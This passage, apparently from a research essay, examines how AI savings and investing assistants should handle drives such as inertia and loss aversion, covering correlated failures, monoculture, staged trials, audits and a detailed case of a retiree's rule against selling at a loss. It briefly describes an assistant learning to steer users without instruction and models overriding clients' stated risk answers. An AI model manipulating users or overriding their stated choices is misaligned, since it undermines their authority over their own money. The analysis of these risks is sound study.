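where E(v) is what it expected to achieve with the new goal and E(u) is what it expected to achieve with the old one. It then gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. But it also has no reason to find out what the worker thinks, or to protect the mechanism that updates its goals.

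**Disclosing the aim.** *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 political issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. A plain label did little, much as a vague warning about the bank's interests did little for investors choosing a fund. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning before the conversation also helped people resist, so the wording probably matters. The savings assistant could tell the worker which reading it is using and why. But if it has learned to steer her without being instructed to, it will have no such instructions to show her, and a warning might also make her discount good advice.

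Before the assistant starts advising the worker, it should save what she says about her inertia in her own words, with her reasons. When it asks again, it should show her the record only after she has given a fresh answer, because seeing the old one first could sway her towards it. She can then say whether she learned something, changed her mind or got used to the assistant's suggestions. She may not know, because people are often unaware of gradual influence. The assistant also shouldn't let the record override her current view, or she would be stuck with preferences she has outgrown.

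**The designer can compare advised people with people the system hasn't advised.** Suppose the designer randomly leaves some workers unadvised, and after three years 60% of the advised workers disown their inertia, compared with 45% of the unadvised. The assistant probably caused the 15-point difference, but the comparison can't show which workers it changed or whether the change was good for them. The advised workers may have changed their minds only because they learned what a low rate costs. The unadvised workers also miss advice that might have helped them, and they may still pick up the assistant's views from colleagues.

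Small effects are also hard to detect. A designer would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-percentage-point difference from a starting level near 50%, at the usual significance level. One worker's record could never reveal an influence that small, so detecting it would require data on a very large number of users.

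## Applying one policy to millions of people

A developer whose savings assistant serves ten million workers has enough data to detect even a small influence on them. But when one policy or model serves everyone, it can also make the same mistake for many people at once, which is called a correlated failure. If the assistant uses an outdated tax table, for example, it will give thousands of workers the same wrong figure on the same day.

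Such a failure is harder to define with inertia. Suppose the assistant treats every worker's inertia as a bias. If nothing settles whether it is one, no worker can show that the assistant misread her. A policy can still let people down without misreading them, even though ten million readings that aren't wrong don't seem to add up to a failure.

### Failures that need no verdict

Some outcomes are bad whether a drive is a value or a bias. Suppose share prices fall and an investing assistant sells part of every client's holdings. Clients gain something by selling if their dislike of further losses is a value, but they should have held if it is a bias. One client's sale hardly moves the price, but millions of sales on the same day drive it down, so the sellers get less for their shares and anyone who held loses too.

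*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a market like this using American share returns from 1990 to 2022. The assistants follow automatic rules, such as halving a client's exposure to shares after a 15% loss. When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with assistants holding 10% of the market, their selling deepened the fall by about 8.6 percentage points.

A shared policy can also reduce the variety in how people live. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this for writing style. Each author ends up at

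(1 − λ)r + λq,

where r is the author's preferred style, q is the style of a shared language model, and λ is the pressure to conform. If we apply the formula to savings, with a shared recommendation of 6% and λ = 0.5, someone who prefers 2% ends up at 4% and someone who prefers 12% ends up at 9%. The gap between them halves. In the writing model, authors may conform more than is best for the group, because each ignores what their distinctiveness is worth to others. Savers may do the same, since people learn what a frugal or a comfortable old age is like partly by watching others who chose differently. Variety isn't always worth keeping, and nobody need mourn it if everyone leaves an overpriced fund. Deciding when it matters takes a value judgement, but not a verdict on inertia.

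People may also come to regret what a policy led them to do. *Who's in Charge?* describes users who sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later said "it wasn't me". One person's regret is weak evidence, but a developer can compare policies by how many people regret them. If 4% of workers regret one policy and 2% another, the difference among ten million workers is 200,000 people. The same study found that a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave a higher score to the answer more likely to displace the user's judgement. A developer who trains an assistant on such scores could give every user an assistant whose advice they may regret following.

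Finally, a policy may cause irreversible changes, such as the loss of an employer match. If everyone uses the same assistant for ten years, the developer may also have no comparison group left to show what workers would have wanted without it.

### Why ten million errors may not cancel

Errors tend to cancel in a large group, but only if they are independent. Suppose the assistant predicts how strongly each worker will regret a change to her account. Each prediction has an error with variance s², and any two errors have correlation r. To find the variance of the average of N errors, we add N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs², then divide by N². The result is

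s²(r + (1 − r)/N).

If r is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. If r is 0.2, the variance is 0.28s² for ten people and 0.208s² for a hundred. It never falls below 0.2s², even for ten million people, and five independent errors would give that same variance.

The formula applies only to errors, and an error requires a correct answer. A developer can apply it to predictions of what workers will do or regret, even if nothing settles whether their inertia is a value or a bias. But the developer can't apply it to the choice between treating the inertia as a value and treating it as a bias, because that choice may have no correct answer.

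Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use this formula to study language models that trade shares. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response explained by the gap between the share's price and its true value. What remained was correlated across models, so averaging even an unlimited number of them could not reduce the variance below about half that of a single model. More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Workers who use different companies' assistants may therefore still share many errors.

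Correlation can also help. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who acted at random with language models, and the price stayed closer to the true value. But they then told every model, in the same false commentary, that the share was worth 25% to 30% less than it seemed. As the models made up more of the market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

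### What splitting the workers changes

In the savings model, forced choice costs each worker $1,250 more than the default on the value reading, or $12.5 billion for ten million workers. Suppose a developer can't decide between the policies and tosses one coin for everyone. On the value reading, there is a 50% chance of the full $12.5 billion extra cost, so the average is $6.25 billion. If the developer instead forces half the workers to choose and gives the rest the default, the extra cost on that reading is certain to be $6.25 billion.

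The table gives the average extra cost and its standard deviation, a measure of how far the cost typically falls from the average.

| How the developer assigns forced choice | Average extra cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One toss for all workers | $6.25 billion | $6.25 billion |
| A toss for each worker, with correlation 0.2 | $6.25 billion | $2.8 billion |
| An independent toss for each worker | $6.25 billion | $2 million |
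| Exactly half the workers | $6.25 billion | $0 |

These are the probabilities that a worker gets each policy, so the calculation doesn't assign a probability to either reading. It also shows that splitting achieves little by itself, because a developer who only adds up dollars has no reason to prefer any row, and each worker has the same 50% chance of forced choice in every row. On the bias reading, splitting gives up half of the $7.5 billion that forced choice would have saved.

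Spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of people affected. Suppose a hardship fund can cover $8 billion of losses, which is enough to cover everything if the developer splits the workers. If one coin toss decides for everyone, there is a 50% chance that $4.5 billion goes uncovered, or $2.25 billion on average. Spread also matters when losses are irreversible, or when the people a policy spares could help those it harms.

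A developer who cares only about the worst case would choose giving everyone the default over the even split. The default costs $7.5 billion whether the drive is a value or a bias, while the even split costs $13.75 billion if the drive is a value.

### The case against monoculture

Researchers call it a "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy every field of the same crop. Similarly, a single flaw can affect every user of the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

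In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up on a list that may contain a mistake, whereas with independent rankings it would choose using its own judgement of the candidates.

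Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, a hiring algorithm can be accurate enough that two competing firms both adopt it, even though they would hire better people on average if neither did. One condition is that when independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

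Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than many people think. They answer the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts the same people out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without under any system, and someone who narrowly misses the first job may be next on the list for the second.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several independent judgements contain more information than one, but note that a single algorithm can combine them. In their simulations, an algorithm that averaged all the firms' estimates picked the best candidates, and firms using separate algorithms did almost as well. A single ordinary algorithm did worst. Firms can also look for information that the shared algorithm lacks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on how much welfare a hiring market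 with shared advice can lose, and concludes that monoculture in such markets doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration most compelling. A system that always recommends whatever has worked best so far may abandon a good option after a few unlucky results and never learn that it was good. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate systems that don't share results are more likely to produce evidence that identifies the better of two options. If each of five systems had an independent 20% chance of abandoning the better option, the chance that all five did so would be about 1 in 3,000.

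This objection is stronger for savings than for hiring. Two firms can't hire the same person, so some of them have to try candidates further down the list. Workers don't compete for contribution rates, so ten million of them can all save 6% without a shortage pushing any of them towards another rate. Kleinberg and Raghavan's argument therefore applies less directly to savings.

Hedden and Raghavan note that large platforms already test options that look second-best, and that users who ignore recommendations provide some exploration without a deliberate test. Inertia reduces this unplanned exploration, because people who stay wherever the assistant puts them reveal little about the alternatives. Exploration also needs a measure of success. Testing could show which policy fewer workers regret, but not whether their inertia is a value.

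Language models may be slow to vary their actions on their own. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments in which models kept acting alike in games that paid them to differ, while people diverged. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) suggests that what makes models good at coordinating also makes systems fragile where a variety of actions is valuable. The freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* gives some reason for optimism, because the models agreed strongly at first but whether they kept agreeing depended on how the market was organised. Prices and limited capacity can push shippers towards different choices, but a 6% contribution rate doesn't become more expensive when everyone picks it.

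### What AI financial advisers have in common

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen if people followed AI advice all their lives. The researchers asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with spending and investing. They adapted these requests to 1,000 simulated people, sent the adapted requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and had each simulated person follow the advice every year from age 22. Income, job losses and investment returns varied as they do in real life.

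Over 99% of the simulated people ended up owning shares, compared with about two-thirds of the survey respondents. Nearly all the simulated people had a substantial savings buffer by age 30, while more than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. By the standards of ordinary economic theory, most respondents would be better off following the advice. But the advice relied heavily on round numbers, and 31% of the recommended saving rates were exact multiples of 10%.

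The advice also countered some disputed drives but not others. To reproduce it with a standard economic model, the researchers had to assume that people give next year's wellbeing about 4% more weight than this year's. They suggest that the language model may have been paternalistic, recommending more saving than people would choose so that they don't save too little. That would treat everyone's impatience as a bias. But the advice didn't correct inertia in investments. When share prices changed, the simulated people let the balance of their portfolios drift about twice as much as real investors do, probably because the advice was mostly about where to put new savings. Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results, so switching provider wouldn't have made much difference.

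However, a shared model didn't treat everyone alike. In simulations, its advice in response to women's requests led to 4.1% less wealth at 60 than its advice in response to men's. The shortfall was 5.7% for requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice. The researchers then added randomly chosen gender labels to requests that didn't mention gender. They attribute about a third of the gender gap in recommended shareholdings to the model's response to the label, and the rest to differences in what men and women wrote. These results assume that everyone follows the advice completely, but real people won't.

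*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested whether investment advice from four OpenAI models responds to a client's circumstances. Across 1,000 invented client profiles, the client's stated risk tolerance largely determined the portfolio for most of the models. Requiring a web search made portfolios more alike across clients for three of the four models.

Their method suits disputed drives because it assumes only that good advice should depend on more than one fact about the client, not that a correct portfolio exists. The developer of a savings assistant could run a similar test by changing what a worker says about wanting to be left alone while keeping the rest of her profile the same. If the recommendation never changes, the assistant is applying one reading of that wish to everyone, even if its developer calls the question open.

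### How much models share their mistakes

Forecasts allow a more direct test because they can be checked against what happened. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the variance formula, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more similar models would never raise that above 1.3.

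Spiro then tested whether these errors had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, the public forecasts on a prediction website moved towards the models' answers. But they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for this, the models had no detectable influence. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and people who forecast as a hobby may be harder to sway than most savers. Spiro also found that human forecasters' errors already followed a similar pattern across topics before ChatGPT, though with only five topics this could be chance. If the models learned their biases from people, a worker who asks a model for a second opinion may just get the common human view again.

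Correlations like these depend on the researcher's baseline. Two students may both fail the hardest questions in an exam without copying from each other. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 questions. After they accounted for question difficulty, most of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

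Their correction can also hide a real monoculture. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' shared mistakes looked like evidence that the questions were hard. Adding other companies' models made the correlation visible again. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Spiro's figure of 0.77 isn't adjusted for difficulty. It may overstate how alike the models are, because a surprising event will make every sensible forecaster wrong at once.

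A developer needs the baseline mainly to choose a remedy. If ten million workers receive the same bad forecast, it harms them all at once, whether the models copied one another's habits or the question was hard. But using a variety of models will help only if other models would have answered differently.

### How the five policies fail at scale

Deferring to each worker should preserve the differences in what people ask for, but the wording of the question can reduce them because every worker sees the same one. If that wording leads an extra 3% of workers to confirm their present rate, the developer has in effect decided for 300,000 people, though its records will list their answers as free choices. An assistant that defers to people may also be partly deferring to itself, because some of their requests may have come from it in the first place. *Who's in Charge?* describes people who repeatedly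 asked Claude what to say in romantic messages and sent its words almost unchanged.

Preserving options fails when people can't all use them at once. A fund that keeps a tenth of its money in cash can let any one of its ten million clients withdraw at any time, but to pay them all in the same week it would have to sell investments quickly at low prices. An assistant that checks each client's options separately will count the withdrawal as available to everyone. Having to accept a poor price in a crisis is bad for clients whether the drive is a value or a bias.

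A poor default harms the people who stay with it. If it costs each of them an avoidable $100 a year and all ten million workers stay, the total is $1 billion a year. Even a default that suits 99% of workers leaves 100,000 with a poor arrangement, and those who never change anything are the least likely to complain. A default that almost everyone has may also start to seem like the normal rate, which would influence workers' answers when the assistant later asks what they want.

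Flagging a drive to many investors at once can move a market. Suppose an investing assistant tells 200,000 holders of an airline's shares, on the same morning, that they may be holding on to avoid taking a loss. If 5% of them sell at once, there will be 10,000 extra sell orders, and the price may fall before most of those orders go through. Similarly, if a neutral statement always presents the same view last, any slant this creates affects every investor in the same direction.

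Hedging can remove the differences between people that it was meant to respect. If the developer moves every worker halfway between 5% and 8%, those who would have asked for 5% and those who would have asked for 8% all end up at 6.5%. A mistake in comparing losses across the readings also affects every account in the same direction. If the assistant instead picks a reading at random and sticks to it, the developer has to decide whether to draw separately for each worker or once for everyone, which would give ten million people the same reading.

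### Varying the policies

Using different policies for different people limits how many of them fail together, but the benefit depends on what the developer varies. In Kohli's simulation, clients' market views behaved like those of about two independent investors, because one provider had most of the users. Perfect diversity of providers would raise that number only to 3.5. Changing the mix of providers made almost no difference to the worst market-wide selling, because the assistants' views mostly moved money from one share to another. The selling came from automatic rules that reacted to the same price changes at the same time. When Kohli varied the settings of those rules, spread trades over several days and limited the assistants' share of trading, the worst selling fell by 63% at no measurable cost to clients. Adding random noise to the assistants' views made things worse.

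*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) asks whether a developer with only one dataset can train several models that don't all fail the same person. It finds that this is possible when mistakes come from randomness in training. For example, if each of five training runs has an independent 10% chance of misjudging someone, the chance that all five misjudge that person is 1 in 100,000.

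Applying one policy to millions of people doesn't work when the data leave some of them out. Suppose 1 worker in 1,000 has an unusual reason for wanting to be left alone. A random sample of 1,000 workers has a 37% chance of including none of them, and every model trained on it would then lack the same information. A sample of 5,000 reduces that chance to 0.7%. But if these workers ignore surveys for the same reason they ignore the assistant, a larger sample of respondents won't help.

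A developer should vary only the policies that the unanimity rule leaves open. Putting some workers in an expensive fund for the sake of variety would harm them on every reading. Even when the policies are all defensible, varying them would treat two workers in identical situations differently, which some will think unfair. Hedden and Raghavan discuss the philosopher John Broome's view that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. This view may help here, because random assignment gives workers equal chances, provided the developer doesn't reserve the riskier policy for people who are unlikely to object.

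### Trials and staged release

If a developer will vary its policies anyway, assigning them at random lets it learn from the differences. It can measure how many workers reverse a change, understand their options or regret the result. Detecting a one-percentage-point difference in how many regret it takes tens of thousands of workers in each group, less than 1% of ten million. The developer should decide before the trial which results would make it abandon a policy. If a small group consents to stay on a different policy, the developer can keep comparing outcomes in later years.

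A trial can miss harms that appear only when everyone takes part. If 40,000 clients sell their shares during a trial, prices may barely move and the policy will look safe, but the same policy could cause a crash with ten million clients. A developer therefore also needs simulations or market data. Kohli proposes an index based on the assistants' total buying and selling, public returns and an estimate of how much trades move prices. The index predicted the worst selling far better than a measure of how concentrated the providers were. Because it uses totals, companies could calculate it together without revealing any client's trades.

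Staged release, in which a developer extends a policy to larger and larger groups, limits how many people an unexpected failure can reach. The early groups have to be large enough to reveal rare harms. If a policy seriously harms 1 person in 10,000, a first stage of 10,000 people has a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a stage of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The developer also has to recognise the case when it occurs, which is harder if the harm is a regret the worker hasn't felt yet.

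The stages also need time between them, but nobody can wait 30 years to see how the first group's pensions turn out. A developer can watch for early signs, such as workers undoing changes or asking the same question again, and leave until last the changes that are slowest to show results and hardest to reverse. Waiting between stages also delays the policy for people who would benefit from it.

### Letting users set the policy

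The developer could instead let each worker decide how the assistant treats her inertia. She might ask it to leave her rate alone, remind her once a year or raise her rate with each pay rise. This respects her authority over her own account and lets people remain different. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, personalised language models can preserve variety in writing style that a shared model would reduce. How much variety they preserve depends on whether each model learns mainly from its own user or from the population average. A savings assistant that personalises its advice by copying workers of the same age and income could still make them more alike.

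Even when users choose their own settings, many of them may end up trading the same way at once. A million people may each have a good reason to tell their assistants to sell when prices fall by 10%, but their combined sales would make the fall worse. The assistant can follow their instructions and still spread out the trades, as long as it tells them beforehand that a sale may take several days.

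The larger difficulty is that many people never open a settings page, and those with the most inertia are the least likely to. If 90% of ten million workers leave the setting alone, nine million get whatever the developer preselected. The developer could randomly assign these workers to the defensible policies, tell each worker which one she has and how to change it, and move people off any policy that proves harmful whether the drive is a value or a bias.

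## Choosing and checking a policy in a single case

Some people tell an assistant how to treat a drive, and the instruction can conflict with something else they want. Suppose a 62-year-old engineer tells her investing assistant never to sell at a loss. She has $400,000 in savings and plans to retire in three years. A fifth of the money, $80,000, is in shares of one retailer. She bought them for $120,000, and the price is still falling.

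Many people now ask an AI about such decisions. In a survey by Choukhmane and colleagues, 48% of respondents had used an AI tool for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

### What each reading implies

Like the investor with the airline shares, the engineer is averse to losses, and she measures them from a reference point, the $120,000 she paid. Economists call this reference dependence. Reck and Seibold (2026), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, model a person who chooses an amount x of some good to maximise

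u(x) + y + v(x, r).

Here u(x) is what the good is worth to her in itself, y is the money she has left for other things, and v is the extra payoff from being above or below the reference point r. In the simplest version, v is Λ(x − r) when x is below r and zero otherwise, so Λ measures how strongly she avoids losses. Her welfare is

u(x) + y + πv(x, r),

where π is again the normative share, here 1 if loss aversion is a preference and 0 if it is a bias. Reck and Seibold treat π as a judgement that the policymaker has to make.

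As with the savings worker's inertia, psychology can't settle that judgement. Reck and Seibold cite an influential study which found that people wrongly expect losses to hurt, and later research suggesting that losses do hurt.

The model leaves out risk, so it fits shares only roughly, but an example shows what it implies. Suppose that spreading the $80,000 across many companies would reduce her risk by an amount worth $6,000 to her, and that she acts as if each dollar of loss she accepts by selling costs her an extra 25 cents. Selling would then seem to cost her $10,000, so she keeps the shares. The table shows two changes that would get her to sell, and how much better or worse off each would leave her.

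| What changes | What she does | Value reading | Bias reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Holds | $0 | $0 |
| She compares the price with $100,000 instead of $120,000 | Sells | +$1,000 | +$6,000 |
| Her broker charges $5,000 to go on holding | Sells | −$4,000 | +$6,000 |

Reck and Seibold prove a general version of this contrast. Under fairly mild conditions, a change in the reference point helps on both readings or harms on both, though by different amounts. Whether a price change helps or harms can depend on the reading. Their main example is German workers, who tend to retire exactly at the official "normal" age. In the simple model, raising that age by a year makes workers better off whether their loss aversion is a preference or a bias, but paying them more to retire later has an ambiguous effect.

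The assistant might therefore help the engineer on both readings by getting her to compare the price with a lower figure. But Reck and Seibold note that their simple model, taken at face value, implies that governments should set the normal retirement age as high as possible. The equivalent here would be for the assistant to make her forget what she paid. The result also assumes that she overweights losses. If she undervalued gains instead, she could behave the same way, but a higher reference point would be better for her.

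Emphasising how much she has lost could also get her to sell. Naik and Reck show that if each further dollar of loss hurts less than the last, people facing extreme losses stop trying to avoid them. Emphasising the loss can help her if her drive to avoid losses is a bias, but it does serious harm if that drive is a value. The assistant should let her choose whether her account page shows the purchase price, and tell her why it is offering the choice.

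### Correcting false beliefs

The assistant starts with facts that matter whether the drive is a value or a bias. It writes: "The shares would have to rise by 50% to return to the price you paid, and they may never do that. Depending on your tax position, selling at a loss could reduce the tax you owe on other gains. Did you know this when you gave me your rule?"

The second sentence needs some support, because many investors hold losing shares in the belief that they will recover. *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998) examined 10,000 accounts at an American broker and found that the later performance of investors' portfolios didn't justify their preference for selling winners. The habit also lowered after-tax returns in taxable accounts. These findings are averages, so the assistant shouldn't use them to imply that this retailer's shares will keep falling.

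If she replies that she thought large companies always recover, the assistant asks whether she still wants the rule. She may withdraw it, and then no disputed drive remains. If she already knew the facts, the assistant moves on.

### Acting where the readings agree

Some changes reduce her risk without a sale. Suppose her dividends automatically buy more of the retailer's shares. The assistant asks, "Shall I put your dividends into your index fund instead?" On the bias reading, this stops a bad position from growing, and on the value reading, it takes away nothing she has said she cares about. If she answers that she is buying more shares to bring down the average price she paid, the change may not be acceptable on both readings after all, and the assistant leaves the dividends alone.

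It should also find out what she means by selling at a loss. Frydman, Hartzmark and Solomon (2018), in *Rolling Mental Accounts*, studied investors who sold one holding and quickly bought another. On those days the investors showed no reluctance to sell losing shares, as if they had carried the old investment over into the new one. Research described by the AAU, an association of American universities, suggests that when the rest of the portfolio is in profit, investors may think of selling a losing share as cashing in part of a winning one.

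So the assistant asks, "If I moved the $80,000 straight into a broad fund, would you count that as selling at a loss?" If she says no and is comfortable with the move, it is better for her on both readings, and the assistant can make it once she confirms. If she says yes, her rule covers the move, and the assistant has to ask about the rule itself.

### Asking about the rule

The assistant could try to infer her attitude from her past trades. *Conv-FinRe* (2026), a benchmark for financial recommendations, estimates how sensitive each user is to volatility and to losses. Such an estimate measures Λ. It can help predict when she will refuse to sell, but it can't supply π.

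Asking also works better than quietly discounting what she said. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven current language models the details of real American households and changed only the answer to a question about financial risk. In one test, they changed that answer by one level on a four-level scale. When the models gave advice without asking about the change, the recommended share of stocks moved by 33.5 percentage points on average. When the adviser asked first and the client said the change was a mistake, the share moved by 1.9 points. The models still responded fully when the client said the change was deliberate. The researchers scripted the clients' replies, so real conversations will probably go less smoothly.

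They also told the models that answers to the risk question were unreliable. The models then advised clients who had refused all risk to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%. An assistant that treated the engineer's rule as noise could override her in the same way.

The assistant first asks her about a possible conflict between her rule and her plans: "You've asked me never to sell at a loss, and you plan to live on these savings in three years. If the two conflict, would you change the rule, change the plan, or keep both, or are you unsure?"

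Two weeks later it asks about the same choice differently: "Counting the $40,000 you are down so far, what is the most you would be willing to lose on these shares in total?" This wording comes from *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2025), which studied about 190,000 traders whose broker made them set limits on gains and losses when they bought. Most planned to get out after a fairly small loss, then changed the limit to allow a larger one as losses grew. Participants in the paper's experiments did much the same with a series of fair bets. But when people who had just won or lost a round were asked for the most they would be willing to win or lose in total, their answers again implied stopping sooner after losses than after gains.

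Heimer and colleagues take this as support for treating the original plan as what people really want. The assistant doesn't need to go that far. A question about totals makes people think about totals, just as a falling price makes them think about getting their money back. The assistant should use the second question to test whether her first answer holds up, without assuming that her second answer is the true one.

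If she disowns the rule both times, the assistant helps her replace it. If she endorses it both times, the assistant has a strong reason to defer. If her answers conflict, the assistant records the case as "unresolved". In the last two cases, it still has to look at her circumstances before choosing a policy.

### Weighing stakes, reversibility, time and other people

A model may not account for these circumstances unless its designer makes it do so. In Ross and Lo's tests of investment advice, time horizon usually affected the advice much less than stated risk tolerance did, and income hardly affected it at all. The engineer's rule could likewise leave her retirement date with little effect on the model's advice.

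The stakes depend on what the money is for. If the retailer failed, she would lose $80,000, or about $3,200 a year if she planned to spend 4% of her savings annually. The assistant asks whether she could pay her regular bills in retirement without this money. If she says yes, that favours deferring to her, but if she says no, the assistant has a reason to propose a change, though not to impose one.

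Whether she can reverse a sale depends on whether the drive is a bias or a value. If it is a bias, she could buy the shares back the next day and lose little beyond fees and any change in price or tax. If it is a value, buying them back wouldn't undo the loss she had accepted. If she holds instead, she can still sell at any time, but she can't recover what the shares lose in the meantime.

She retires in three years, so the assistant can wait two weeks between questions. But the matter has to be settled before the month she retires, when she might have to sell at whatever price she can get. If she were retiring in three months, the assistant would ask both questions in the same week and accept less reliable answers.

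Finally, the assistant asks whether anyone else owns the savings or depends on them. If her husband owns half of the account, the assistant needs his answer as well.

### If she stands by her rule

Suppose her pension covers her bills and the shares are hers alone. She knows the shares may never recover. She says she would keep both the rule and the plan, and two weeks later she says she is prepared to lose the whole $120,000. Her answers are consistent, and she could still live as she intends if she lost it all.

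The assistant defers and writes, "I'll keep the shares. I would have sold some, because a fifth of your savings depends on one company, but this is your decision. I'll raise it again only if the company's position or your retirement plans change."

The assistant records that she endorsed the rule for this holding, with both dates and both wordings, but doesn't record her loss aversion as a value. If she later loses part of her pension, the answer about her bills no longer holds, and the assistant reassesses the stakes.

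### If her answers conflict

Now suppose she will need to start drawing on the savings in her first month of retirement. She says she would keep the rule, but two weeks later she answers that she couldn't bear to lose more than $50,000 in total. Under the rule she would hold at any price, but under the limit she would sell after losing another $10,000. When the assistant points out the conflict, she says she doesn't know which she wants.

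The assistant considers proposing that she sell half. The risk from a single holding grows roughly with the square of its size, so selling half would cut the $6,000 risk cost by three quarters, a gain of $4,500. If her reluctance to sell is a value, how much she would lose by selling half depends on what she dislikes about selling.

| Choice | Bias reading | Value reading: a bigger loss hurts more | Value reading: any sale hurts equally |
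|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sell half | +$4,500 | −$500 | −$5,500 |
| Sell all | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | −$4,000 |

If selling half would hurt as much as selling everything, then selling half is the worse option whether the drive is a value or a bias, and the assistant shouldn't suggest it. So the assistant asks her, "Would selling half feel about half as bad as selling everything, or just as bad?" She says it would feel about half as bad.

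The assistant then writes: "If you agree, I'll sell half the shares today and put the $40,000 in a broad index fund. I'll keep the rest for six months, but sell them if they fall another 25%, which would bring your total loss to about $50,000. After six months we'll look at this again. Your rule still applies to everything else."

The choice of fund matters because investors who carry a loss over into a new share tend to pick a more volatile one to win the money back, according to Chicago Booth's account of the research on reinvestment. The limit also needs some protection, since the traders in Heimer and colleagues' study often moved theirs. The engineer could agree in advance to wait three days before any change to the limit takes effect. Even then, the price could drop past the limit before the assistant sells.

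If she refuses the compromise, the assistant keeps all the shares, because an "unresolved" entry doesn't permit it to break her rule. If she accepts but doesn't respond at the six-month review, the exception ends and her rule covers the remaining shares again. This default favours the value reading, and the assistant should tell her so when she agrees.

### How the five policies compare

The table applies each policy to the engineer's shares. In the worst cases, the retailer fails or she comes to regret a sale.

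| Policy | Can the designer state it without a verdict on the drive? | Can she contest it? | Worst case on the value reading | Worst case on the bias reading | Can she undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer: follow her rule | Yes, if the reason is her authority over her own money | Yes, by changing the rule | She loses $80,000, a risk she chose to take | She loses $80,000 because of a bias | She can sell at any time, but can't recover a fall |
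| Preserve options: hold, and build a cash reserve from other savings | Partly, because waiting favours the value reading | Yes, if the assistant tells her the deadline | The reserve earns less, and the shares may still fail | She loses $80,000 while waiting | Yes, until she needs the money |
| Conservative default: hold and buy no more unless she answers | Partly, because someone has to compare losses across the readings | Only if she notices it | She misses a chance to lower her average price | She loses $80,000 without having made a choice | Yes, apart from any fall |
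| Flag the tension: describe both views | Yes, if the wording calls neither one a fault | Yes, by ignoring it | She feels pressed into selling and regrets it | She ignores it and loses $80,000 | She can buy back the shares, but has still taken the loss |
| Hedge: sell half | Yes, but it needs weights or her consent | Yes, if the assistant asks first | She accepts a $20,000 loss she wanted to avoid | She loses the remaining $40,000 | Partly, for the same reason |

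Four of the policies can leave her with the full $80,000 loss, while selling half caps any further loss on the shares at $40,000. But selling half is the only policy that makes her break her rule, so the assistant proposes it only when she can't say whether she wants to keep the rule.

### What an auditor should check

Even if nothing settles whether the engineer's loss aversion is a bias, an auditor can check whether the assistant followed the procedure and whether irrelevant details changed the result. But the auditor can't then judge whether the assistant's treatment of her was right or wrong.

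The first check is whether the order of the two views changes the policy. The auditor runs a few hundred client files with the views in each order and compares the resulting policies. Running the same wording twice shows how much the results vary by chance. In Bakshi and colleagues' audit, repeating a prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, while changing a risk answer moved it by 24 to 35. Their main audit and its checks cost about $98 in fees, so expense is not a good reason to skip this check.

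The assistant itself may also lean towards one reading. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a test in which a model owns two assets, one that has risen in price and one that has fallen, and chooses which to sell. The researchers then swap the gain and the loss. A model that sells the risen asset in both versions is reacting to past price changes rather than to the assets. An auditor could apply the same swap to the advice the assistant gives clients.

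The auditor should next check how often the assistant records "unresolved". Nobody knows the right rate, but a rate near zero suggests that the assistant is pushing people into verdicts, and a very high one suggests that its questions are confusing or that it gives up easily. Test clients make the rate easier to interpret. If half are scripted to hold a firm view and half to contradict themselves, the assistant should record "unresolved" far more often for the second half. The auditor should also read the assistant's questions. In Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark, an assistant loses four points out of ten if its clarifying questions miss the most important unknown. An assistant that asked the engineer about her favourite industries but never about her bills would deserve that penalty.

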